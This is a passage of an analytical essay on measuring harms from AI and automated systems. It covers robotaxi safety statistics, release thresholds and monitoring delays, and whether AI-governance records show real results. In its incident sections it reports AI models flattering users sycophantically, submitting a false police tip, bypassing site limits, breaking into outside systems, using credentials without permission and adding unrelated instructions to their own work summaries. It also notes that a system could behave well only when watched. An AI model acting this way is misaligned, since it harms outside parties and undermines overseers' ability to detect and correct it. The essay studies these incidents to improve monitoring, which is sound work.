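*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from transport researchers, including some about who controls the evidence. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and wanted controlled experiments. The Argument's reply to the critics, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, accepts that outside analysis would be more credible but points out that outsiders already have the data to do it. The IIHS study has since partly answered this objection, though not on mileage.

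Another objection is that many Waymos are empty. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, expects fewer injuries to occupants because there are fewer occupants. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in their crashes had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was in the car. Empty cars therefore explain some of the difference in injuries, but probably not most of it, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments were also 82% rarer.

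The choice of human drivers is also debatable. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted people, so it reflects average driving rather than what a careful driver could achieve. It also includes old cars with fewer safety features. To account for the age of the cars, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims were 92% rarer with Waymo than with human drivers overall and 90% rarer than with people driving recent models, so newer cars explained little of the gap.

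A passenger might want to know how Waymos compare with taxis. The group Impact NYC compared them with New York's for-hire fleet and concluded that Waymos had significantly more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller (2026), who writes a newsletter on transport, rejects that finding. The question is hard to settle because, according to Waymo, no public source covers both the crashes and the mileage of such fleets across a wide range of outcomes.

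Koopman also argues that companies should restart the count after each major software update, since different software drove the earlier miles. Waymo replies that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Both points are fair, because the total averages many versions, but a new version may not drive enough miles to be judged before the next one replaces it.

Finally, these comparisons cover only surface streets, so the 82% figure can't be used to judge whether California was justified in banning Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. The state recently imposed that ban after a string of incidents, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

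### Why deaths are still too rare to judge

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. By the 3/*n* rule, this rules out only rates above 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in about 2.2 per 100 million miles, so Waymo's rate could still have been almost three times as high.

By January 2026 Waymo had driven about 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, neither of which it caused. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this made its death rate higher than the average American driver's. The rates are 1.6 per 100 million miles for Waymo and about 1.25 for human drivers. But the human figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while the Waymo figure counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo. The IIHS study's figure of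 2.2 is a better comparison because it also counts vehicles, and it would make Waymo's rate lower than the human one. Two crashes are too few to support either conclusion, because the 95% interval for Waymo runs from 0.2 to 5.7, which includes both human figures.

The estimate has improved since then, but not enough to distinguish Waymo's rate from the human ones. If those two crashes were the only fatal ones up to June 2026, Waymo's rate was 0.7 per 100 million miles, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.7, which still includes both human figures. A third fatal crash followed in Dallas in August, and again Waymo did not appear to be at fault.

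Waymo would have needed to drive 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier than the average driver, at one death per 80 million miles. When the company was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that this would take perhaps 20 years. Waymo has now driven more than that distance, but with at least one death. If its cars halve the death rate, it would need about 2 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing this, and Koopman has suggested the same distance for a clear comparison. At Waymo's recent pace of roughly 16 million miles a month, that would take another nine years, or less with a larger fleet.

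Waymo accepts that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths and meanwhile uses other evidence, including less serious crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions are so much more frequent that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in them. But fewer minor crashes need not mean fewer deaths. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a given crash deadlier. In the IIHS study, someone was unbelted in 5 of the 33 occupied Waymos.

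Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of crash that people cause, but reconstructing human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

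### Harms for which nobody can estimate a rate

Some harms have never happened, such as an AI system helping someone kill thousands of people, or a software fault making a whole fleet of cars crash at once. The 3/*n* rule still gives an upper bound, but the bound is unreliable here because the rule assumes that future cases will be like past ones and independent of each other. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights, and many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections at the same time. The miles they had driven on ordinary days were not separate tests of what the fleet would do in a blackout. Similarly, a billion harmless conversations are weak evidence of what a model would do for the first skilled attacker who finds a way around its safeguards.

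One alternative is to break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose a catastrophe requires a dangerous output (one use in 1,000), a filter that misses it (one in 1,000) and a person able to act on it (one in 100). Multiplying these gives one catastrophe in 100 million uses. But if the method that produces the dangerous output also defeats the filter every time, the true figure is one in 100,000. The estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand even when each step is measured accurately, because nobody has observed the steps together.

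Developers also rely on deliberately difficult tests, which predict everyday rates poorly. Williams and colleagues still consider them crucial for stress-testing and for very rare risks. If a system fails such a test, the harm is possible, but passing is weaker evidence that it is not, particularly if attackers can try things the testers did not.

In some industries, a company combines such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Waymo's includes a description of the system, the methods and measures used to check it, and the test results. A safety case can omit a hazard that nobody thought of, but the company can check many of its assumptions long before a disaster. For example, if it assumes that remote staff can help any stranded car within a minute, the company can measure how long they take, including on a day when hundreds of cars need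 help at once.

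## Turning measurements into decisions

Suppose the benefits office finds that its tool wrongly stops twice as many payments as forecast. The finding helps only once someone restricts, fixes or withdraws the tool. That can take weeks if the office hasn't agreed in advance what counts as a bad result and who must respond.

### What to settle before release

Before releasing a system, an organisation should decide what threshold will trigger action, who will be responsible and have the authority to restrict or withdraw the system, how soon they must act, and what rule they will follow to revise the test that missed the problem.

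The threshold is the reading at which the organisation must respond. The office forecast 200 wrong flags per 100,000 claims, with a range of 130 to 300, so it could decide to go back to the previous version of the tool if the rate exceeds 300. Rao and colleagues report that participants at NIST's workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" of this kind to trigger reviews or corrections. IHI advises health systems to set thresholds at which they formally reconsider whether to keep using a tool.

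A threshold on the wrong measure can make a model look better than it is. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC was above the usual minimum, so it appeared to work well, but an oversight committee found that most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were flagged wrongly. IHI warns that staff who receive ten alerts a week, with only one or two correct, will soon ignore them all. It doesn't report whether the hospital withdrew the model.

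The owner is the person who acts when a reading crosses the threshold. According to IHI, some organisations share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Their different knowledge helps them interpret a result, but one of them should be able to switch the model off without waiting for the other two to agree.

The deadline should start when the reading crosses the threshold. If it starts at the next committee meeting, the number of people harmed will depend on when that meeting is scheduled.

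The last rule applies when the office's pre-release test missed a problem. The office could give itself a month to write a new test, then run it on both the faulty version and the one before it. The faulty version should fail and the earlier one should pass. If both pass, the new test can't detect the problem either.

### What a week of delay costs

Suppose people use a system a million times a week. The organisation forecast 10 harms per 100,000 uses, or 100 a week, but the real rate is 20 per 100,000, or 200 a week. If going back to the previous version would restore the forecast rate, each week of delay results in 100 more harms than forecast.

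An organisation that counted every harm would notice a large change quickly, because chance alone rarely moves a weekly count of 100 outside 80 to 120. Most organisations can check only a sample. If this one checks 100,000 uses a week, it expects to find 10 harms at the forecast rate, but it would find 15 or more about one week in 12 by chance.

Acting on a false alarm also has a cost. The previous version may make mistakes that the new one avoids, and staff may have to redo work. Suppose a needless week on the old version does as much damage as *C* harms, and *p* is the chance that the rate really has doubled. Waiting another week then costs 100*p* harms on average, while going back now costs *C*(1 − *p*). Going back is the better choice when:

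*p* > *C* ÷ (100 + *C*)

If a false alarm is as bad as 100 harms, the organisation should act once a doubling is more likely than not. If it is as bad as 25 harms, the organisation should act once the chance of a doubling reaches 20%.

The organisation can then work out which count gives that chance. Suppose experience suggests that one update in ten doubles the rate, so the odds start at 1 to 9. Finding *k* harms in the sample is 2^*k* × e^(−10) times as likely at the doubled rate as at the forecast rate, where e is about 2.718. For 18 harms, that is about 12 times. The odds rise to 12 to 9, a 57% chance of a doubling. For 17 harms the chance is only 40%, so an organisation that puts the cost of a false alarm at 100 harms should set its threshold at 18. The table shows the thresholds for three different costs:

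| Cost of a false alarm, in harms | Act if the chance of a doubling exceeds | Threshold, in harms per 100,000 uses checked | Ordinary weeks with a false alarm | Average extra harms before a real doubling triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 16 | 4.9% | 120 |
| 100 | 50% | 18 | 1.4% | 140 |
| 400 | 80% | 20 | 0.3% | 190 |

A count of 20 is enough to act on in all three rows. The threshold also depends on how risky the update was. If a doubling had seemed as likely as not from the start, the threshold in the middle row would fall from 18 to 15.

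This simplified calculation assumes that the rate has either stayed the same or doubled, that reviewers recognise every harm in the sample, and that one more week of data would show whether the rate has doubled. Even so, it shows that the exact threshold can matter less than how long a decision takes afterwards. If the rate has doubled, raising the threshold from 16 to 20 leads to about 70 extra harms. Sending the result to a committee that meets once a month adds an average wait of about two weeks, which leads to about 200.

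### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

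OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and its testers' unease. It relied on the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback showed that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the update was in use for roughly five days.

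That is a quick response, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week, that would have been about 700 people a day. OpenAI's longer account doesn't estimate the real number or say what measurement would have led the company to withdraw the update. Because OpenAI completed the rollout in two days, nearly everyone had the new version before the company understood the problem. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people while OpenAI watched the results.

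Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It had already been testing for deception and made-up facts, but had mostly used the results to track progress. It also committed to blocking a launch based on people's judgement alone, even if the A/B test looks good. This gives testers' doubts more weight, though the account doesn't name anyone who can veto a release.

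According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI now often turns a known failure into a fixed test that it repeats on later models. The scores still need checking against real use. In one study, models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests if they often reasoned about what a test was meant to check. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models, but a threshold based on the score itself would have been less reliable.

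### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites in ways the company didn't intend, including submitting forms they should not have submitted and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. No customers were using the models at the time, but a test meant to reveal risks before release still affected outside organisations and created new risks.

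Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* says the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

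A false homicide tip from Claude went to spam and never reached investigators. Claude submitted it on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it was a failure of monitoring, because Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it.

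Anthropic ended the testing process that had produced the tip. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, expanding an earlier suspension that had covered only cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that access will return once the company confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. When Anthropic tried the new safeguards on the reported cases, they blocked every one. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. A better test would use cases that the people who built the safeguards had never seen.

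The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It found them by searching records of its models' actions, a method that shows the behaviour happened but not how often.

Anthropic had acted much faster in July, after discovering that Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. But the earliest break-ins it then knew of dated from April, so nobody had noticed them for about three months.

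Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, had also missed a break-in from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff found it in August, in additional relevant records they discovered while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

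The company also paused some training and moved teams to other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old role. Conditions for restarting are useful because, without them, a company under pressure to resume work may do so before fixing the problem.

### Where the time goes

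OpenAI has also reported delays in discovering misbehaviour by its internal models. The table adds two of its cases, from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, to those above:

| Case | Happened or began | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days |
| OpenAI internal model used credentials it had no permission to use | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 10 days |
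| OpenAI internal model added unrelated instructions to its own work summaries | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 22 days |
| Claude's false tip to police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |
| Earliest known break-in by Claude | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |

These are individual cases that the companies chose to publish, so they can't show which company is quicker on average. GPT-4o's problem was probably found fastest because it affected ordinary conversations, where many users could see it. The other four left traces mainly in records that someone had to search.

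Public bodies can lose time at a later stage, as HMRC did when it matched Child Benefit claims with travel data. After calls from claimants jumped, HMRC took about two weeks to recognise that it had to act and roughly another two to stop opening new enquiries. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first two weeks. If the people whose payments HMRC stopped in that month were eligible at the same rate as in the scheme as a whole, the delay affected over 8,000 eligible people.

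Amsterdam had less trouble deciding to drop its welfare tool, because it had stated its aims and run a pilot before committing itself.

A poor result can also justify changing how people use a system. Penda Health did this in Kenya when it kept AI Consult but coached the clinicians who were leaving its warnings unresolved.

### What breaks the loop

A measure can stop being informative once people or training methods optimize for it. This is Goodhart's law, which participants at NIST's workshops named as a major obstacle to monitoring. Suppose the benefits office judges its managers by the number of successful appeals, assuming that fewer of them mean fewer mistakes. A manager can lower the number by making the tool more accurate, but also by making the appeal form harder to find.

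The same thing seems to have happened with GPT-4o, partly through its training. In this kind of training, a developer scores the model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. OpenAI's early view was that several changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably contributed, because people sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes OpenAI admitting that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

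The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs ratings. If training had taught the model to please people in ways that were bad for them, this would have looked like an improvement in the test. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one measure out of training. For sycophancy, reviewers could check whether the model agrees with false statements, without knowing which version of the model they are reading.

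Commercial pressure can distort the decision even when the measurement is sound. Some of NIST's participants complained of a "move fast and break things" attitude in high-consequence fields. Withdrawing a product costs a company money immediately, while the harm from keeping it often falls on other people. In the example above, a company could count its lost revenue as part of *C*, the cost of a false alarm. The company should write down its figure for *C* before release, because if it chooses one only after an alarm, it can always pick a value high enough to justify waiting.

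Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some releases and paused some training, but that neither is stopping. Such pauses show that a bad result can sometimes outweigh the pressure to continue, but not how often a company has seen a worrying result and carried on.

The result may also reach someone who can't act on it. An analyst at the benefits office might see the rate double but be allowed only to mention it in a monthly report. Similarly, OpenAI's testers could express doubts before the GPT-4o launch, but the company could go ahead anyway. An organisation can check for this weakness by sending a made-up bad result through the usual channels and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can restrict the system.

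Deployers have a further problem when a vendor controls the model. Participants told NIST that they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before using them. The benefits office can switch its tool off, but it can't return to last month's version if the vendor has deleted it. Its contract could require the vendor to keep the previous version available for, say, three months after each update. The office also needs enough trained staff to handle claims without the tool. Otherwise switching it off would leave claimants waiting, and the owner couldn't sensibly use the authority to do so.

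### Should a threshold trigger action automatically?

An automatic response is appealing because people hesitate and organisations have reasons to wait. The system would be restricted whenever a measurement crosses the threshold, without anyone having to decide.

One objection is that random variation causes false alarms. The threshold of 18 in the example gives one in only 1.4% of ordinary weeks, but an organisation that tracks 20 separate harms with similar thresholds will get at least one false alarm about one week in four. Staff who see that many will stop taking alarms seriously. Requiring two bad weeks in a row would remove nearly all false alarms, but when the rate really had doubled, it would delay the response by at least a week, allowing another 100 harms.

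A less demanding solution is to check more uses before taking any other action. After finding 16 harms in its sample, the organisation could check another 400,000 uses from the same week. It would expect to find about 40 harms at the forecast rate and 80 at the doubled rate, and chance would rarely make one rate look like the other. If the extra checking took two days, the delay would lead to about 30 more harms.

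People can also game fixed thresholds. If the system must be shut down after 18 harms, a reviewer who has found 17 has a reason to call the next one borderline. AI systems might do something similar. Some of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed warn that a system could behave well only when it detects monitoring. Leaving the decision to a manager's discretion doesn't solve this, because people can slant the evidence they give the manager just as easily. It helps more if the people counting harms have no bonuses or deadlines that depend on the result, and if someone rechecks a random sample of the cases they marked as harmless.

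The hardest objection to answer is that relying on a number means losing judgement, because a number can't reflect everything an informed person knows. Switching off a clinical tool because of one kind of error could expose patients to other errors that the tool was preventing. GPT-4o's launch also supports the objection, since the tests looked good and the people who sensed a problem were right.

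That case is an argument against releasing a system automatically when its numbers are good, but not against restricting one automatically when its numbers are bad. An organisation can let a threshold stop a system while still requiring a person's approval to start or restart it. It can also let the owner overrule an automatic stop, if the owner gives written reasons and the exception expires after a few days. The owner keeps the final say, but the system stays restricted unless they decide to keep it running.

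Automatic action makes most sense where a false alarm does little harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm interrupts only one test, so by the formula above even a small chance of real trouble justifies the interruption. Withdrawing a tool that thousands of clinics rely on is far more disruptive. In that case, the system could automatically stop adding new clinics and call the owner, who would have a day to decide about the existing ones.

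## Telling working governance from record-keeping

An organisation can name an owner, set a threshold and write down a deadline without ever acting on a measurement. Regulators, auditors and claimants mostly see only its file, which will look much like that of an organisation that switched off a harmful system last month.

Suppose one benefits office has a governance programme that reduces harm, and another has one that changes nothing. Both have an inventory entry, an impact assessment and a signed approval for every tool. A reader can't tell from these documents which programme works, because both kinds of programme produce them about equally often and their content doesn't depend on what the tools went on to do.

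### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Written with odds, it is:

odds after = odds before × *P*(evidence | programme reduces harm) ÷ *P*(evidence | programme changes nothing)

The table starts from even odds, meaning a 50% chance that the programme reduces harm. The probabilities in the middle columns are invented:

| What an outsider learns | Probability if the programme reduces harm | Probability if it changes nothing | Chance that it reduces harm |
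|---|---|---|---|
| The file is complete | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| The file is incomplete | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| A forecast was wrong, and the office changed a decision as a result | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% |
| No such case is on record | 0.40 | 0.95 | 30% |

A complete file is almost no evidence that governance is working, because a programme that changes nothing would have one 90% of the time. An incomplete file is stronger evidence of a problem, so an assessor can reasonably worry about missing documents without being reassured by a full set.

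Adding documents doesn't help much. Ten documents, each with the probabilities in the first row, would raise the chance to 63% if they were independent, but they rarely are, because the same compliance team usually writes all ten.

The third row describes an office that predicted 200 wrong flags, counted 500 and went back to the previous version of its tool. A programme that changes nothing will rarely have such a case on record, because it reverses no decisions and may not have made any forecasts.

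The argument depends heavily on the assumption that 90% of ineffective programmes produce a complete file. If a complete file took so much honest work that only 30% of them could produce one, finding it would raise the chance that a programme is effective to 76%. The argument therefore applies to documents that are easy to produce without changing anything else.

### Why organisations keep files that change nothing

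Sociologists described such organisations long before anyone governed AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, job titles and procedures because outsiders regard them as proper. These bring legitimacy and funding whether or not they help with the work. When official procedures get in the way, the organisation keeps them officially in place but lets staff work as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

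This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Managers trust that their colleagues are following the procedure, and they avoid inspecting the work closely because an inspection might reveal the gap. Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to play down data on results. A hospital, for example, would count the patients it treated and pay less attention to how many it cured. Surveys of US hospitals about AI fit this pattern, since nearly all the hospitals can name an accountable person but the surveys contain no harm rates. Cost and missing data could also explain why the rates are absent.

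Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) explains why outside checks may not close the gap. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's own system for checking it, and organisations respond by producing records that auditors can examine. Power described two ways this can go wrong. A separate department may satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, or staff may reshape their work around the audit. In the second case, record-keeping can itself do harm. A reviewer at the benefits office who spends the morning writing a justification for every flag has less time to clear the queue, so claimants wait longer for their money.

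An organisation can also follow its procedures and still achieve nothing. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, 2012) distinguishes policies that nobody follows from policies that people follow but that have little connection to the intended result. The benefits office might review every flag as its policy requires, even though the reviewers have too little information to recognise an honest claimant. An audit that checked only whether the reviews took place would miss this problem.

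These theories explain how governance could become detached from results. They don't establish how common this is in AI, but two public records allow a partial test.

### The US federal inventory

Each US federal agency lists its uses of AI in an annual inventory and answers a questionnaire from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) about each one. The combined inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, tried to follow individual systems from one year to the next. The entries had no lasting identification numbers, so the researchers matched them by title, description and office, and linked 1,332 entries from 2024 to entries from 2025.

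How an agency classifies a system determines how much the agency has to disclose about it. In 2025, agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals only for systems that were in use and classified as "high-impact". Of 272 matched uses that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 (16%) were not classified as high-impact in 2025. Agencies moved 16 of these to a category that requires a written reason and the other 28 to "not high-impact", which doesn't require one. They gave no reason for 18 of those 28.

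When agencies had to give reasons, they often gave standard ones. The 109 written justifications in the 2025 inventory contained only 69 different texts. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its justifications, restating the definition of high-impact AI and saying the system didn't meet it. One of the 32 was for LexisNexis Accurint, whose outputs the department described identically in both years but which it no longer counted as affecting rights.

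Some of these changes may be correct. OMB had merged two older categories into one, and an agency might reasonably have decided on review that a system mattered less than it had thought. But offices also classified the same tool differently. In the 2025 inventory, the Office of Justice Programs listed PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, as high-impact, while the Bureau of Prisons listed it as not high-impact.

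Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of the high-impact systems in use, or 44.9%. One agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), accounted for 94 of those blanks and apparently left the question unanswered for every such system it had. All other agencies together left only 8 of about 133 entries blank, or 6%.

A filled-in answer wasn't necessarily more useful than a blank. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was already using a tool to screen job applicants' CVs when it wrote that a later assessment would identify the tool's potential impacts. For many of its systems, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by saying that the person responsible had relied on the department's governance practices.

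Answers also disappeared. In 2024 VA listed race or ethnicity among the factors in its Care Assessment Needs Score, along with age, sex and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left the question blank. Das and colleagues note that an answer about governance can disappear because OMB dropped the question, the agency reclassified the system, the agency left the answer out, or the system changed. The latest inventory looks the same in all four cases, though only the last is a change in what the government does with AI.

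DHS's Hurricane Score shows how much a reader can miss by looking at only one year's inventory. The score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for the people it assessed. In 2024 DHS named false positives and bias as risks and described a way to contest an outcome. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives and said the law ruled out appeals, without explaining either change.

There is little data for tracking monitoring over time. Agencies had to answer a question about continuing monitoring in both years for only 26 of the 1,332 matched uses, and they answered it both times for 16 of those. The answers cover only whether monitoring exists. OMB doesn't ask for the results, so an agency could complete every field without revealing whether its system had harmed anyone.

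Das and colleagues studied what agencies wrote, so they can't tell how well any agency governs its systems in practice. An agency with excellent controls and careless paperwork would look bad in their data.

Comparing the inventory with other records might help, because agencies keep them for different purposes. In *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026), Emma Lurie and colleagues combined the inventory with notices about government databases of personal information and with agencies' requests to collect information from the public. According to Das and colleagues, Lurie's team had trouble following systems across the three sources because the inventory lacks lasting identifiers, describes systems in uneven detail and appears only once a year.

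The problem extends beyond the United States. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), Das and Guha examined 8,368 records from 17 registers and inventories. They concluded that the registers don't directly reflect how governments use AI, because the contents depend on who must report, what counts as AI and which questions officials ask. Officials rarely ask about appeals, risks or outside evaluation. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of all 409 systems in Canada's federal register, found plenty of information about technical abilities and efficiency but little about staff training or how officials handle uncertainty.

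### What agencies did at the deadline

A deadline backed by a penalty ought to reveal more than a questionnaire. Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around high-impact AI or stop using it. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. Most of the responses still fit both explanations:

| What the agency did | If its governance was working | If it was only keeping records |
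|---|---|---|
| VA filled in nine fields on safeguards for 90 high-impact systems | Staff had assessed the systems | Staff had completed the form |
| VA moved four others out of use or back to development | The systems weren't safe enough | Moving them removed the need to answer |
| Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact | A general office assistant doesn't decide anyone's case | The new label removed the duties |
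| Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short | It stopped risky systems | It struck off systems that nobody used |

Labor's explanation is harder to judge because its statement didn't include which systems it stopped or how many people had been using them. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring procedures as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete.

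VA's update shows why the number of blank answers is a misleading measure of governance. The update cut the share of high-impact systems with no stated impacts from 45% to about 4%, assuming the other agencies' answers stayed the same. The drop may reflect months of careful assessment, but it would look the same if staff had filled in the form over a weekend, and it doesn't show whether any patient became safer.

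Several agencies, including Justice, DHS and Health and Human Services, had posted no update when FedScoop published its article. A missing update is stronger evidence of poor governance than a complete update is of good governance, though DHS had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain its missing update. In July, DHS retired four systems, including Hurricane Score.

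### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results each year across sexes and racial or ethnic groups. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. A missing report may therefore mean that an employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or ignored the law. Any number of the 373 employers without a report, from none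 to all, could have been breaking the law. The study calls this ambiguity "null compliance".

The city's enforcement record was equally hard to interpret until the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, repeated the city's checks. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, which could have meant that nearly everyone was complying. In December 2025 the Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement up to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

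If the department's one finding was among those 17, it had caught about 6% of them. The auditors' findings are only potential violations, and an investigation might not confirm them all, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference. The department had also not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, the kind of gap between written procedure and practice that Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

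The auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools. Operators misdirected 75% of the calls, so those calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints would therefore have been poor evidence that applicants had nothing to complain about.

The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including routing complaints better and, where appropriate, conducting interviews and seeing demonstrations of the tools. It had mostly read what employers published, and demonstrations would show it how a tool works. Even perfect enforcement wouldn't show how many people lost a job unfairly, but New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which could help estimate that number.

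The city's governance of its own AI has a similar weakness. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), a state audit credited the city with a steering committee, definitions and guidance, but raised concerns that some risk assessments were voluntary and that agencies reported their own tools.

### What records are good for

A strong argument for record-keeping is that people can't later hold an organisation to account for something it never wrote down. If the 2024 inventory had not survived, Das and colleagues could not have discovered that answers had vanished. The Comptroller's staff could repeat the city's review because employers had published their audits. Even if a document proves little when an organisation files it, it may become strong evidence once somebody compares it with what happened next.

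That defence is right, but only for records that help someone check what happened. If the benefits office saves the tool's version, the date and a case number with every flag, an investigator can later work out which claimants a faulty version harmed. A signed statement that the office takes fairness seriously won't help with that. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a list of changed questions, reasons for every reclassification and separate codes for the different kinds of missing answer. None of these would make the government's AI safer by itself, but they would let outsiders check whether anything had changed.

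Writing an assessment may also prevent harm, because someone who has to list the ways a tool could hurt claimants might notice a problem and fix it before release. An organisation with dozens of AI projects could test this by randomly assigning teams to complete either a full assessment or a one-page form, then comparing the harm their systems cause. If the two groups did equally well, it could drop the full assessment and spend the time on monitoring.

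Another objection is that successful prevention leaves no evidence, so demanding evidence of results seems unfair to the organisations that are best at preventing accidents.

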